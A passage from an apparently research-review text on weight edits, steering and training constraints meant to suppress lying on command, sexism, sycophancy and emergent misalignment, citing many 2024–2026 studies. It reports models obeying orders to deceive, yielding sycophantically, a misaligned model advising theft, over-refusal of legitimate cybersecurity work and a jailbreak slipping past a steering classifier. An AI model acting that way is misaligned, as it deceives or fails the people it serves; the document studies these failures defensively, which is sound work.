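Some evidence suggests that misbehaviour reuses ordinary parts of a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared fine-tuned models with the originals, neuron by neuron, and found that fine-tuning had reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining. The models included some with emergent misalignment and some with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. This fits Soares's picture, but the comparison also helped an auditor discover the hidden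 behaviours. Misbehaviour made from ordinary parts can therefore still be detectable, at least if a copy of the model from before the fault is available.

No such copy exists for a fault that developed gradually during training. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work on neurons, points out that interpretability research is partly meant to anticipate novel behaviour in unexpected situations. Gradient scoring and activation contrast both need examples of the misbehaviour, or at least prompts that call for it, so neither can select weights for a form of deception that nobody has thought of.

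## When is the suppressed behaviour the right one?

Suppose someone deletes exactly the weights that let a model state falsehoods on request, without harming its mathematics or grammar. The edit works as intended and stops a fraudster from using the model to deceive customers, but it also stops a novelist from using it to write dialogue for a character who lies. Both uses need the same computation, and whether one is harmful depends on who is asking, why, and what they do with the result.

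A model receives only text, so if a novelist and a fraudster send the same text, no weight edit can make the model help one and refuse the other. If the novelist mentions a novel, an edited model can treat the two requests differently, but only if its weights respond to that difference, and the fraudster can also claim to be writing a novel.

### Orders to lie

The most detailed measurements come from Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, who edited five small open models to stop them obeying orders to lie. They tested the models on LIARS' BENCH, in which the system prompt orders the model to deceive the user about a factual statement, and on AI Liar, a set of 1,012 general-knowledge questions with instructions to lie. The table shows the average share of honest answers.

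| Method | LIARS' BENCH | AI Liar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 54.5% |
| Instruction to be honest | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| Activation steering | 78.7% | 74.8% |
| Weight edit by set difference | 76.6% | 72.3% |
| Weight edit by contrast score | 84.9% | 79.4% |

The contrast edit did best on average, but its lead over the best alternative was statistically clear on only three of the five models. The edit also helped more when a model lied often to begin with. On LIARS' BENCH, honest answers rose from 31.0 to 87.7 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 80.9 to 90.8 per cent in Falcon3-3B.

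The results for the OLMo-2 family are inconsistent. In the main results, OLMo-2-7B scores 72.5 per cent after the edit, slightly higher than with the honesty instruction. In an appendix, the same model scores 60.3 per cent after the edit, far below the 77.5 with the instruction, and the reported averages fit the 1-billion-weight version better. In OLMo-2-32B, the instruction did better than the edit on LIARS' BENCH (82.8 against 69.8 per cent) but much worse on AI Liar (28.6 against 52.7). An operator who controls the prompt should therefore try the instruction first.

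The edit seems to weaken obedience to any request for something false, whatever its purpose. Edits built from story requests reduced lying by an average of 22.2 percentage points, compared with 18.3 for edits built from requests for an honest-looking mistake and 13.5 for edits built from direct orders to lie. The edit doesn't make a model honest in general, though. On LIARS' BENCH prompts that give the model a reason to lie without ordering it to, Llama's result barely changed (4.4 per cent before the edit and 5.4 after). Incentive-driven lying in another benchmark, MASK, didn't change either.

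That is a problem for the novelist, because story requests were among the best examples of what to suppress. The next table shows how often each model complied with the 150 legitimate requests for false statements, which were for stories, role-play and counterfactuals.

| Model | Unedited | Weight edit | Steering | Honesty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 68.0% | 63.3% | 96.0% |
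| Phi-4-mini | 88.0% | 78.0% | 86.0% | 75.3% |
| Falcon3-3B | 82.7% | 70.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 70.7% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.7% | 72.7% | 80.7% | 64.0% |

The edit reduced compliance by 8 to 29 points on four models. The edited models refused at most 3 per cent of the requests. When they did not comply, they usually still wrote something but included the true fact, or had the character admit that the claim was false. Role-play compliance fell most on Llama, from 98 to 54 per cent. Compliance on counterfactuals stayed higher, between 80 and 96 per cent across the five models. A correction may be a worse failure than a refusal, because the user gets a finished story and has to notice that a character who was meant to lie is telling the truth.

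The alternatives have drawbacks too. The honesty instruction reduced Qwen's compliance by 17 points, twice as much as the edit did. It barely reduced Llama's compliance, but a third of the orders to lie still worked.

General ability fell as well. MMLU accuracy dropped 3.4 points on average and 8.4 on Llama. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, dropped 6.2 points on average and 12 on Phi. In a separate test on questions that models could answer when asked plainly, Llama's accuracy fell from 92.4 to 60.5 per cent. All these edits passed the researchers' perplexity check.

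### Orders to be sexist

For a second edit, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues wrote 25 questions about gender and paired each with two instructions, one to answer in a sexist way and one to answer fairly. They then tested the models on 116 new questions, using system prompts with instructions to give sexist answers. In one example, the system prompt instructed Llama to belittle women, and the user asked whether women can be good software architects. The unedited model ridiculed the idea. The edited model did not follow the instruction and answered that women can be excellent architects.

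On average, the edit cut the share of sexist answers from 57.9 to 24.3 per cent. An instruction to answer fairly reduced it to 30.2 per cent and steering to 50.9. The edit and the instruction together reduced it to 11.9 per cent, partly because they often failed on different questions. On Llama, the edit failed on 38 questions and the instruction on 44, but both failed on only 19, and the combination failed on 6.

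A language model judged these answers. Four people rated a sample of 40 replies per method and found sexist content in 38 per cent of replies from the edited model, 48 per cent from the model given the fairness instruction and 53 per cent from the model with neither. Their ratings put the methods in the same order as the language model's did but showed a smaller improvement, and with so few replies the differences weren't statistically significant.

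The edit raised perplexity by 4 to 14 per cent and lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points. It also made two models worse at following harmless style instructions, such as to talk like a pirate or answer in rhyme. Llama followed 79.2 per cent of these after the edit, down from 95.8, and Qwen followed 66.7 per cent, down from 87.5. There were only 24 such instructions, so the drops amount to four replies for Llama and five for Qwen.

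Another side effect suggests why this happened. The sexism edit to Llama was built without any prompts about lying, yet it raised the model's honest answers on LIARS' BENCH from 37.9 to 74.7 per cent. The researchers conclude that part of what they remove is a shared mechanism for obeying instructions to write something the model otherwise wouldn't. An editor who thinks of this as "the sexism edit" could easily miss its effects on other behaviour.

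The tests included no legitimate requests for sexist speech. A playwright may need dialogue for a bigot, and a company training a moderation filter needs examples of what the filter should catch. If the edit stops the model from following unusual instructions, it would probably not follow these requests either.

### Finding flaws in software

The text often reveals a legitimate purpose for lying, but it may not reveal one in computer security. Someone who finds a memory error in a web server does the same analysis and pastes the same code into the model whether they go on to patch the error or exploit it.

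Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse to help cybersecurity defenders. They collected 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B) refused 12.2 per cent of them, counting vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals. The rate was highest for some of the most important work, at 43.8 per cent of requests to make a system harder to attack and 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malware. The models refused no requests to read logs.

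The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of other requests. They also refused more often when a request said the work was authorised (21.8 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent without such a statement). Those requests might have been riskier to begin with, so the researchers also rewrote refused requests to remove the claim of authorisation. The refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Attackers often pretend to be authorised, and the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

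These refusals came from safety training, not a weight edit, and newer models may behave differently, but the study suggests how an edit could go wrong. A classifier given a numerical summary of each request's meaning predicted refusals fairly well (an AUROC of 0.83), while one given only the presence of attack words and claims of authorisation did little better than chance (0.57). Campbell and colleagues infer that the models refuse whatever is close in meaning to harmful requests. An edit based on the contrast between attack requests and ordinary instructions would probably have the same effect, because a defender's question about malware is much closer in meaning to an attacker's question than to a request for a recipe.

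Relying on the stated purpose fails in the other direction. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two requests that differ only in the preamble, where three frontier models refused one and complied with the other. The framework instead scores the substance of a request: how much it would contribute to an attack, how dangerous that attack would be, how much defenders would gain, how often legitimate users need such help, and how technically complex the request is. This is a sensible way to decide what to suppress, but everyone who asks for the same thing still gets the same answer.

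*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that dual-use knowledge limits unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget specific knowledge or behaviour. Security is one of its examples. Details of a vulnerability are useful to a security professional but dangerous in the hands of an attacker, so whether the model should know them depends on the setting. A model made to forget a type of vulnerability may also write code that contains it, or fail to recognise it in someone else's code.

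Barez and colleagues add that harmful abilities can come from combinations of harmless knowledge. A model that has lost the instructions for an exploit may be able to rebuild them from basic programming concepts. Trying to prevent this by deleting the harmless knowledge removes too much useful ability. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of removing all high-school chemistry from a model to stop it from working out something dangerous, and calls this likely overbroad.

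These arguments aren't based on measurements, and the blind spots may be smaller than they imply. Pruned models that could hardly write harmful answers could still explain fairly well why a request was dangerous. But defenders need to find the flaw that a piece of malware exploits, and a model that can label the malware as dangerous can't necessarily do that.

### Agreeing with the user

Developers want to reduce sycophancy, such as when a model drops a correct answer because the user sounds doubtful. But a model should still change its answer when the user is right. An edit that makes the model stubborn would score well on a sycophancy test in which the user never gives a good reason to change the answer.

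Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that both behaviours come from a general process of revising answers in light of new information. They gave four frontier models questions along with someone's claim about the answer. Half the claims corrected a mistake the model would otherwise have made. Claude Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's answer 21 per cent of the time against Sonnet's 78 per cent, but it also adopted far fewer answers from a source described as reliable (27 per cent against 98 per cent).

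They also tested the idea in open models by pruning a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy. Sycophancy fell and general benchmark scores stayed largely intact, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The researchers had not used such corrections to choose the weights, so this is good evidence that the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights. The neurons that Gao and colleagues linked to hallucination may be another case of this overlap, since those neurons seem to promote compliance in general.

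In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap among neurons. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect in two cases: when a user objected without giving a reason, and when the model received a note with real evidence. The top 50 neurons in each ranking shared 32 to 45 members, depending on the model. The corresponding directions had a cosine of around 0.6, so by the projection formula, removing one would cut the signal along the other by about a third.

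Even so, some edits can reduce sycophancy much more than legitimate agreement. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, told Llama-3-8B that cats are better than dogs and, separately, that dogs are better than cats. The model tended to agree with both. Steering it away from agreement reduced its agreement rate on topics like this from 93 to 9 per cent. Agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, still fell by about a fifth.

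Buchan also found that the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement in largely different sets of directions. The steering vector had an equal component along both, so it couldn't separate the two. The distinction needed to suppress only sycophantic agreement may therefore exist inside the model even when a simple average difference between agreeing and disagreeing activations doesn't capture it.

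### Refusing

Most safety edits try to strengthen refusal, but refusing a harmless request is a fault. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. Steering models towards refusal increased refusals of harmful and benign prompts in parallel, until both were close to their maximum.

Someone annoyed by unnecessary refusals might delete the refusal direction instead. In the same paper, removing a direction computed from 11 different sets of refusals reduced refusals broadly across the categories. The categories' exact directions differ but share a large component, so an edit meant to stop a model refusing questions about malware could also lead it to answer requests that are incomplete or beyond its abilities, where it would sometimes have to make something up.

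### Better examples

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest adding more varied reference prompts, including some that call for legitimate falsehoods, so that the edit spares them. The input channel whose activity averaged 6 under orders to answer falsely and 1.5 under orders to answer truthfully had a contrast of +0.53 under their scoring rule. If half the reference prompts instead came from novelists, and the channel's activity on those were 5, the reference average would rise to 3.25 and the contrast would fall to 0.27 × 6 − 0.73 × 3.25, or about −0.75.

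The channel no longer qualifies for editing, so the novelist is unaffected, but whatever the channel contributed to obeying fraudsters remains. The new examples help only if they reveal other channels that already respond to fraudsters and not to novelists.

Removing the story prompts from the set to suppress might help a little, but it can't be the whole solution, because the steering vectors in the same study came only from direct orders to lie, and they reduced Llama's compliance with legitimate requests even more than the edit did.

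Ma and colleagues tested richer examples by training models further with direct preference optimisation instead of weight editing. They trained some models only to resist pressure, and others to resist pressure and accept evidence. The table shows the changes in Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. "Yielding" means giving up a correct answer without a reason, and "updating" means correcting a wrong one when given evidence.

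| Test questions | Yielding, pressure only | Updating, pressure only | Yielding, both | Updating, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Facts about obscure subjects | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training only against pressure badly hurt performance on checking claims, and adding examples of good updating repaired nearly all of the damage. But on numerical reasoning, the combined training made the model yield more than before. Across four models and four sets of questions, it did not improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 cases. Three of those 7 were on Qwen3-8B, perhaps because it rarely yielded to begin with.

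The researchers also tried to separate the two behaviours by removing from each steering direction its component along the other. This raised the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding from 5 to 10 out of 36.

### Edits that act only on some inputs

If the harmful and legitimate cases differ in the text, the operator can check for the harmful case before intervening. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, a 2024 paper, does this with a condition vector, a direction in the model's activations that indicates a harmful prompt. The system adds a refusal vector only when the activations match the condition. On seven models, this raised refusals of harmful prompts and left refusals of harmless ones largely unchanged, whereas adding the refusal vector every time raised both.

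*THESIS-MoE* (2026) gives a similar reason to avoid unconditional changes. Subtracting a fixed sycophancy component on every input reduced the influence of the user's opinion, but it reduced useful ability along with it. (Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion was worse, since it increased that influence by 8 to 29 per cent.)

Some methods make finer distinctions. *GAPS* (2026) models each neuron's activity under wanted and unwanted behaviour as two bell curves, and changes the neuron only if its current activity is more likely under the unwanted one. If the curves are equally wide, with an average of 1 for wanted behaviour and 3 for unwanted, the method changes the neuron when its activity is above 2. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes other systems that adjust the strength of the intervention to the prompt or use a separate detector to decide when to refuse.

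All these methods are only as good as their detectors. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a classifier to decide when to steer. This avoided much of the damage to ordinary performance, but the classifier missed some unsafe prompts, and a jailbreak that evades it would turn the protection off. The conditional-steering experiment took its harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. These are much easier to tell apart from harmful requests than a defender's requests are from an attacker's.

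The intervention can also be required to leave benign activations unchanged. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a matrix that produces a refusal vector from malicious activations and a near-zero one from benign activations. In its demonstrations on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, benign activations hardly moved, while those of jailbreak prompts shifted towards refusal.

The toy layer shows when such a constraint can't work. The inputs were (1, 2, 0) for the plain question, (1, 2, 3) for the novelist and (1, 2, 4) for the order to lie. An edit that adds a matrix D to the weights changes the output by Dx. To protect the plain question and the novelist, D has to give zero for both. But

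(1, 2, 4) = 4/3 × (1, 2, 3) − 1/3 × (1, 2, 0),

so D must also give zero for the order to lie. No edit to this matrix can stop the lie and spare both of the others. A conditional method could, by intervening only when the third input exceeds 3.5.

A real layer has thousands of inputs, which leaves more room for a selective edit, but the problem returns whenever the harmful activations are a weighted sum of the protected ones. This becomes more likely as an editor protects more legitimate uses. Conditional methods avoid the problem by deciding when to intervene, which a fixed change to one matrix can't do. But they usually have to run alongside the model, so they lose the main advantage of a weight edit.

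### Different models for different users

When an attacker and a defender send the same text, the information that tells them apart has to come from outside the model. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks the identity of security workers and then blocks fewer of their requests. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reported in April that the programme was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its highest tiers gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's model fine-tuned for defensive work with fewer restrictions. In May, OpenAI followed it with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited preview for organisations that protect critical infrastructure (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders*).

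Weight edits would suit this arrangement well. A company could give the public an edited model and vetted users the original, and it would need to store only the original and a list of changes. A fiction publisher could get the original, which can still write characters who lie. The novelist would no longer have to persuade the model that a request is for fiction, because the account would determine which version responds.

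Vetting has gaps. A thief can steal a verified account, and a vetted employee can misuse one. A student or an unpaid maintainer of open-source software may have a good reason to look for flaws but no employer to vouch for it. OpenAI's approach still leaves some refusals, according to the company's help page. Tiers don't work for models that anyone can download. The developer has to choose one set of weights for everybody, because it can't take back an unedited version once it's released.

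### When the loss is worth accepting

For some harms, blocking everyone may still be right. Suppose an edit costs legitimate users n answers, each worth b, and lowers the probability of a disaster by p. If the disaster would cost H, the edit is worthwhile when

p × H > n × b.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit stops a model from answering a million questions about dangerous pathogens, and that each answer would have been worth $10. The edit then costs $10 million. If it also lowers the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in 100,000, it saves an expected $100 million, so it would be worth making even if all the questions came from honest scientists. A pathogen also can't be recalled once it is released, while scientists who lose an answer can still ask a colleague or read a journal.

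OpenAI's programme follows similar reasoning. According to Tarre's May report, it still blocks activity such as credential theft, even for vetted defenders.

The argument is much weaker for lying, sexism and sycophancy. An occasional false answer does limited damage, and people often have good reason to ask a model to write fiction or change its mind. An edit like the one to Llama, which spoiled more than a quarter of legitimate requests for falsehoods, would be hard to justify in a general assistant. It might be fine in a model that only answers questions about bank accounts, because its users don't need it to write fiction.

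Even for grave harms, p is easy to overestimate. It should count only the disasters that this edit would prevent, so it is small if the same information is in a textbook or available from another model. It is smaller still if the edit is incomplete. Orgad and colleagues' pruned Llama kept about half of its harmfulness on a new set of requests, so the edit might have done little to hinder a determined attacker while honest users bore all of its side effects. The lost answers can also have large benefits, such as helping someone develop a vaccine or patch a hospital's computers.

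## Can the behaviour be blocked before it is learnt?

A developer can try to prevent a fault that fine-tuning would cause, either by editing the weights before training starts or by restricting what training can change. Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, is a convenient test case because researchers can repeat the same short training run with and without a safeguard.

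The aim is to train a model that learns the narrow lesson without the broad misbehaviour. In most of these experiments the narrow lesson is bad behaviour, such as giving reckless financial advice, and researchers count it as a success if the model still learns it. The bad advice stands in for the useful skill a real developer would want to teach. Using it also makes the test hard, because the behaviour to keep resembles the behaviour to block.

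### Pruning first

Orgad and colleagues used three sets of examples: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. From each set, they used 1,000 examples to choose which weights to delete and kept 5,000 for fine-tuning. They gave the prompts from the 1,000 examples to a model already fine-tuned on the bad advice and collected its answers. They scored the weights on these answers much as they had for harmful requests, again sparing weights needed for ordinary answers. The candidates for deletion were the top 0.001 to 0.01 per cent of weights, depending on the model and subject. After deleting the chosen weights, they fine-tuned the pruned model on the other 5,000 examples.

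They then asked eight open-ended questions in two formats. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment if a judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and if it was not about the subject of the fine-tuning.

Pruning reduced emergent misalignment, but deleting random weights of similar size did not. For example, when a user complained about their husband, an unpruned Qwen2.5-14B trained on bad medical advice recommended stealing from him, while the pruned one suggested couples therapy. Pruning weights chosen using one kind of bad advice usually also reduced misalignment after training on another kind. Pruning weights chosen for harmful answers helped only occasionally, and much less, so a developer who has pruned a model against harmful requests can't assume it is protected against emergent misalignment.

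A pruned model might behave better only because it can't learn the bad advice. To check this, Orgad and colleagues scored how strongly the models showed the behaviour taught in fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 10, using the prompts that had been used to choose which weights to prune. Before fine-tuning, the models scored at most 0.54. Afterwards, the pruned and unpruned models had almost the same high scores, so the pruned models had still learnt the behaviour, and pruning had only changed how far it spread.

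Useful ability mostly survived, with occasional losses such as the drop in Qwen2.5-14B's coding scores. Orgad and colleagues suspect that their choice of settings caused some of these losses. A bigger practical drawback is that the method needs answers from a model that has already gone wrong, so the developer has to suspect the data and train on it once to find the weights to prune. Transfer between subjects reduces this problem, since one round of pruning might protect against several later datasets. But all three subjects tested involve bad advice to a user, so it is not yet known whether the protection extends to something as different as insecure code.

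### Removing concepts during training

Another option, concept ablation fine-tuning, stops the model from using certain directions while it trains, without editing the weights first. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) tested this on models learning to write insecure code.

The researchers first fine-tuned a model normally and looked for directions that stood out in its activations. They used either principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations before and after fine-tuning differ most, or a sparse autoencoder. A researcher read the text that most strongly activated each direction and picked the directions that seemed misaligned, such as those associated with crime, violence or secrets. The team then fine-tuned the original model again while projecting those directions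 out of its activations, which also blocks the training signal that flows back through them. The projection is removed after training, and the model then runs normally.

Misalignment fell about tenfold overall. It fell 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B when directions were found with principal components, the better of the two techniques. The models still wrote insecure code, but they were much less misaligned than models that had learned to write equally insecure code from a shorter run of ordinary training, so the method does more than slow learning. Directions that a person had picked by reading worked better than random ones or those that ranked highest.

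The method needs no examples of the broad misbehaviour, only the training data or the fine-tuned model's replies to generic chat prompts. This would help if a model behaved well in every test but badly after release. But someone has to recognise the unwanted concept. In one toy task, the researchers could not find separate directions for two similar kinds of grammar question, and the method failed. For emergent misalignment, kh4dien and colleagues think that adding examples of good behaviour to the training data would probably work better.

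### Penalising features

A gentler constraint lets the model use the unwanted features but penalises strengthening them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, applied this to Llama-3.1-8B. They compared a normal model with one that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice, and listed the autoencoder features whose activity had changed most. They then used steering to find which of these features made the normal model misbehave when strengthened and the misaligned model behave better when weakened. They kept 20 features, all in layer 20 of 32.

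During fine-tuning they minimised

L = L_task + λ Σ max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)²,

where z_k is the activity of feature k in the model being trained, z_k⁰ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original, and λ sets the strength. If a feature has activity 0.5 in the original, raising it to 0.8 adds 0.09 to the sum and lowering it to 0.2 adds nothing. (For features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned, the penalty applies to decreases instead.)

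Without the penalty, 40 per cent of answers to a separate set of test prompts were misaligned. With λ = 1,000, the figure was 21 per cent and the answers were about as coherent as before. With λ = 100,000, it was 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, cutting misalignment from 38 to 3 per cent with little extra incoherence.

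The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Averaged over six subjects, a penalty with λ = 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93 per cent, raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points and reduced success at the narrow task by about 4 per cent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe this as no degradation, which slightly overstates the result. The test set also has only 29 prompts. Random features gave no such protection, so the choice of features matters.

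These results come from a single pass through the training data. When the researchers trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the layers after layer 20, so its return didn't require those layers to learn to work around the penalty. When they took a model in which misalignment had returned and replaced its layer-20 activations with the original model's as it wrote each token, the misalignment disappeared. The signal behind it was therefore already present by layer 20, presumably in directions that the 20 features didn't cover.

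A new search of layer 20 found more features that could steer misalignment, and penalising the old and new ones together kept the rate lower over longer training runs. An editor could repeat this several times without knowing whether they had found every such feature. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* suggests why misalignment returns despite the penalty. Models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow subject, but misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution, so a penalty has to keep counteracting what training favours.

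### One subspace, two ways to remove it

If projecting a direction out of the activations prevents misalignment, keeping that direction out of the weight updates might give the same protection. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) tested both methods on Qwen2.5-14B.

The directions came from the original model, before any bad fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the writer as careful. Only the description changed, so the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. Repeating this over many prompts gave up to four directions in each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Together they form what Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

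Adding the main direction to the untouched model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect over the same range. The next table shows the results when Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice under different restrictions. Narrow adherence is the share of finance answers that were as bad as the training was meant to make them.

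| Matrices trained | Restriction during fine-tuning | Broad misalignment | Narrow adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven types | None | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Seven types | Subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Seven types | Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| Two types | None | 26.7% | 0.801 |
| Two types | Subspace removed from weight gradients | 26.6% | 0.819 |
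| Two types | Only the subspace kept in weight gradients | 11.5% | 0.507 |

Removing the subspace from the activations prevented the misalignment completely. The effect lasted through a second pass of training (0.02 per cent misaligned, against 25.3 per cent with the subspace left in), whereas the effect of a penalty on selected features may not. But the model also stopped giving bad financial advice, and Nadaf had set a limit of five points on the loss of that behaviour before the experiment.

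The fall in adherence from 0.902 to 0.000 is hard to interpret because the same judge's alignment score determines both columns: an answer counts as broadly misaligned if it scores below 30 on general subjects, and as adhering to the narrow task if it scores below 50 on finance. Anything that raises alignment everywhere therefore lowers adherence. A harmless fine-tuning task scored 1.000 under the same restriction, but that result was just as predictable, because high alignment counts as adherence when the task is harmless. The experiment can't distinguish a model that has lost a skill from one that has stopped being reckless, and Nadaf did not test general ability. In the pruning experiment, by contrast, a separate score for the taught behaviour stayed high.

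### Why the weight version failed

The two removals are different operations, so the table doesn't compare the same edit in two places. In the activation runs, Nadaf trained small add-ons to seven types of matrix, but in the gradient runs only to the two types that write to the residual stream. Each result should therefore be compared with the unrestricted run of its own kind, which for the adherence of 0.819 is the run that scored 0.801.

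A more basic difference is that the activation projection removes whatever lies along the subspace, while the gradient filter only restricts what the new updates write. If r is a blocked direction of length one and training changes a matrix by ΔW, the filtered matrix is W + (I − rrᵀ)ΔW. The signal it writes along r is

rᵀ(W + (I − rrᵀ)ΔW)x = rᵀWx.

The update adds nothing along r, but the signal along r still depends on the input x, which training can change through earlier layers. Suppose the original matrix's output along r is twice its second input, which is normally 0 on harmless questions. If earlier layers learn to raise that input to 3, the signal along r rises from 0 to 6. The filter would allow this because no update wrote along r, but the activation projection would remove the signal.

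Projecting r out of the whole matrix would delete it too, because that edit also changes the part of the matrix that was there before training. But it still wouldn't reproduce Nadaf's activation projection, which acts on the running total after layers 18, 24 and 30, because no single matrix produces that total. An editor could project the directions out of every earlier matrix that adds to the total, but this would also remove them from all the layers in between.

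Nadaf also tried three weight edits on models that were already misaligned, and none removed the misalignment. One subtracted the part of the fine-tuning update that lay along the persona subspace, but this was only 0.3 per cent of the update. Another projected the subspace out of the matrices that write to the residual stream. When Nadaf then added the main direction back to the activations, the edited model started to favour misaligned answers at the same dose as the unedited one.

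That test is weaker evidence against the edit than it seems, because adding the direction by hand bypasses the matrices that the edit changed. A second check gives stronger evidence: when Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97 per cent of them lay in the subspace that the edit was meant to clear, so some part of the model was evidently still writing to it. These checks measure the probability the model assigns to prepared answers, and Nadaf didn't have a judge assess what the edited models write.

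Directions taken from weight changes did somewhat better. Nadaf collected eight from models that had already become misaligned and prevented a new fine-tuning run from changing the weights along them. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers 3.6 times as much as blocking random directions did. But the judged rate of misalignment only fell from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent, and the model became much less inclined to portray a bad character on request.

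These results all come from one model, so they don't show that weight edits can't work. Orgad and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by pruning weights. They chose which weights to prune by estimating each one's effect on the answer, instead of translating a direction from the activations. That estimate includes the effect of everything between the weight and the output. Nadaf lists as untested a similar option, which uses directions based on the gradient of the misalignment measure itself.

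### Supplying the trait during training

Runjin Chen and colleagues published Anthropic's work on persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a model's average activation when it shows a trait, such as a tendency to hallucinate, minus its average activation when it doesn't. Steering after training subtracts this vector whenever the model runs. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which used preventative steering as a baseline, gives the rule as h ← h + αv, where h is the activation and v is the persona vector, applied at one layer for every token. It reports that α = 5 worked better than α = 1.

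Adding a trait through steering during training can prevent the model from learning it. Suppose that fitting the training data requires activations to move 5 units along v. If steering supplies those 5 units, the weights don't need to change to supply them, and the trait disappears when the steering stops. If the developer instead subtracts 5 units during training, the weights have to supply 10 to fit the data, and all 10 remain when the subtraction stops. This may be why steering a 7-billion-weight model away from misalignment during training raised the misaligned share from 24 to 51 per cent in an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that Nadaf describes, though there was only one run for each condition.

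A reader of the post by kh4dien and colleagues pointed out that their method removes a direction during training while preventative steering adds one, and that both seem to work. One explanation is that the model gains little by changing its weights to write along that direction, since the projection deletes whatever they write there and steering already supplies the signal.

Removing a direction after training may be less effective than removing it during training. When Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of an already misaligned model, misalignment fell only from 27.9 to 17.7 per cent, whereas it fell to zero when the projection was in place throughout training.

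Neither kind of steering appears to reduce useful ability much. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) compared them on three models and two traits, and found MMLU scores and coherence essentially unchanged. But preventative steering against hallucination also made models refuse more harmful requests. The success rate of these requests fell by 39 to 85 percentage points, far more than hallucination did. A developer may welcome this effect, though it was unintended. Steering against sycophancy changed safety only slightly, for better or worse depending on the model and the benchmark.

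Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their penalty preserved more of the model's performance on the narrow task than either kind of steering, at a comparable reduction in misalignment. But the penalty can become less effective with longer training. According to Nadaf, Chen and colleagues also tried penalising a trait's direction during training and had a similar problem, as the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

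### Learning the task and staying aligned

*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) plots how well a model learnt its task against how well it behaved elsewhere, for several strengths of each method. The best methods lie along a curve at the upper right of the plot, where learning the task better means behaving somewhat worse elsewhere.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and allowed each method about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these into the training data slightly reduced good behaviour on general questions. Giving them more weight improved behaviour but made the model worse at its task. The best results came from direct preference optimisation and from a simple penalty on changes to the model's predictions,

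L = L_task + β × KL,

where KL measures how far those predictions have moved from the original model's on the good examples, and β sets the strength. Even these methods could not avoid the trade-off. (In the comparison by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, a penalty of this type did worse than theirs.)

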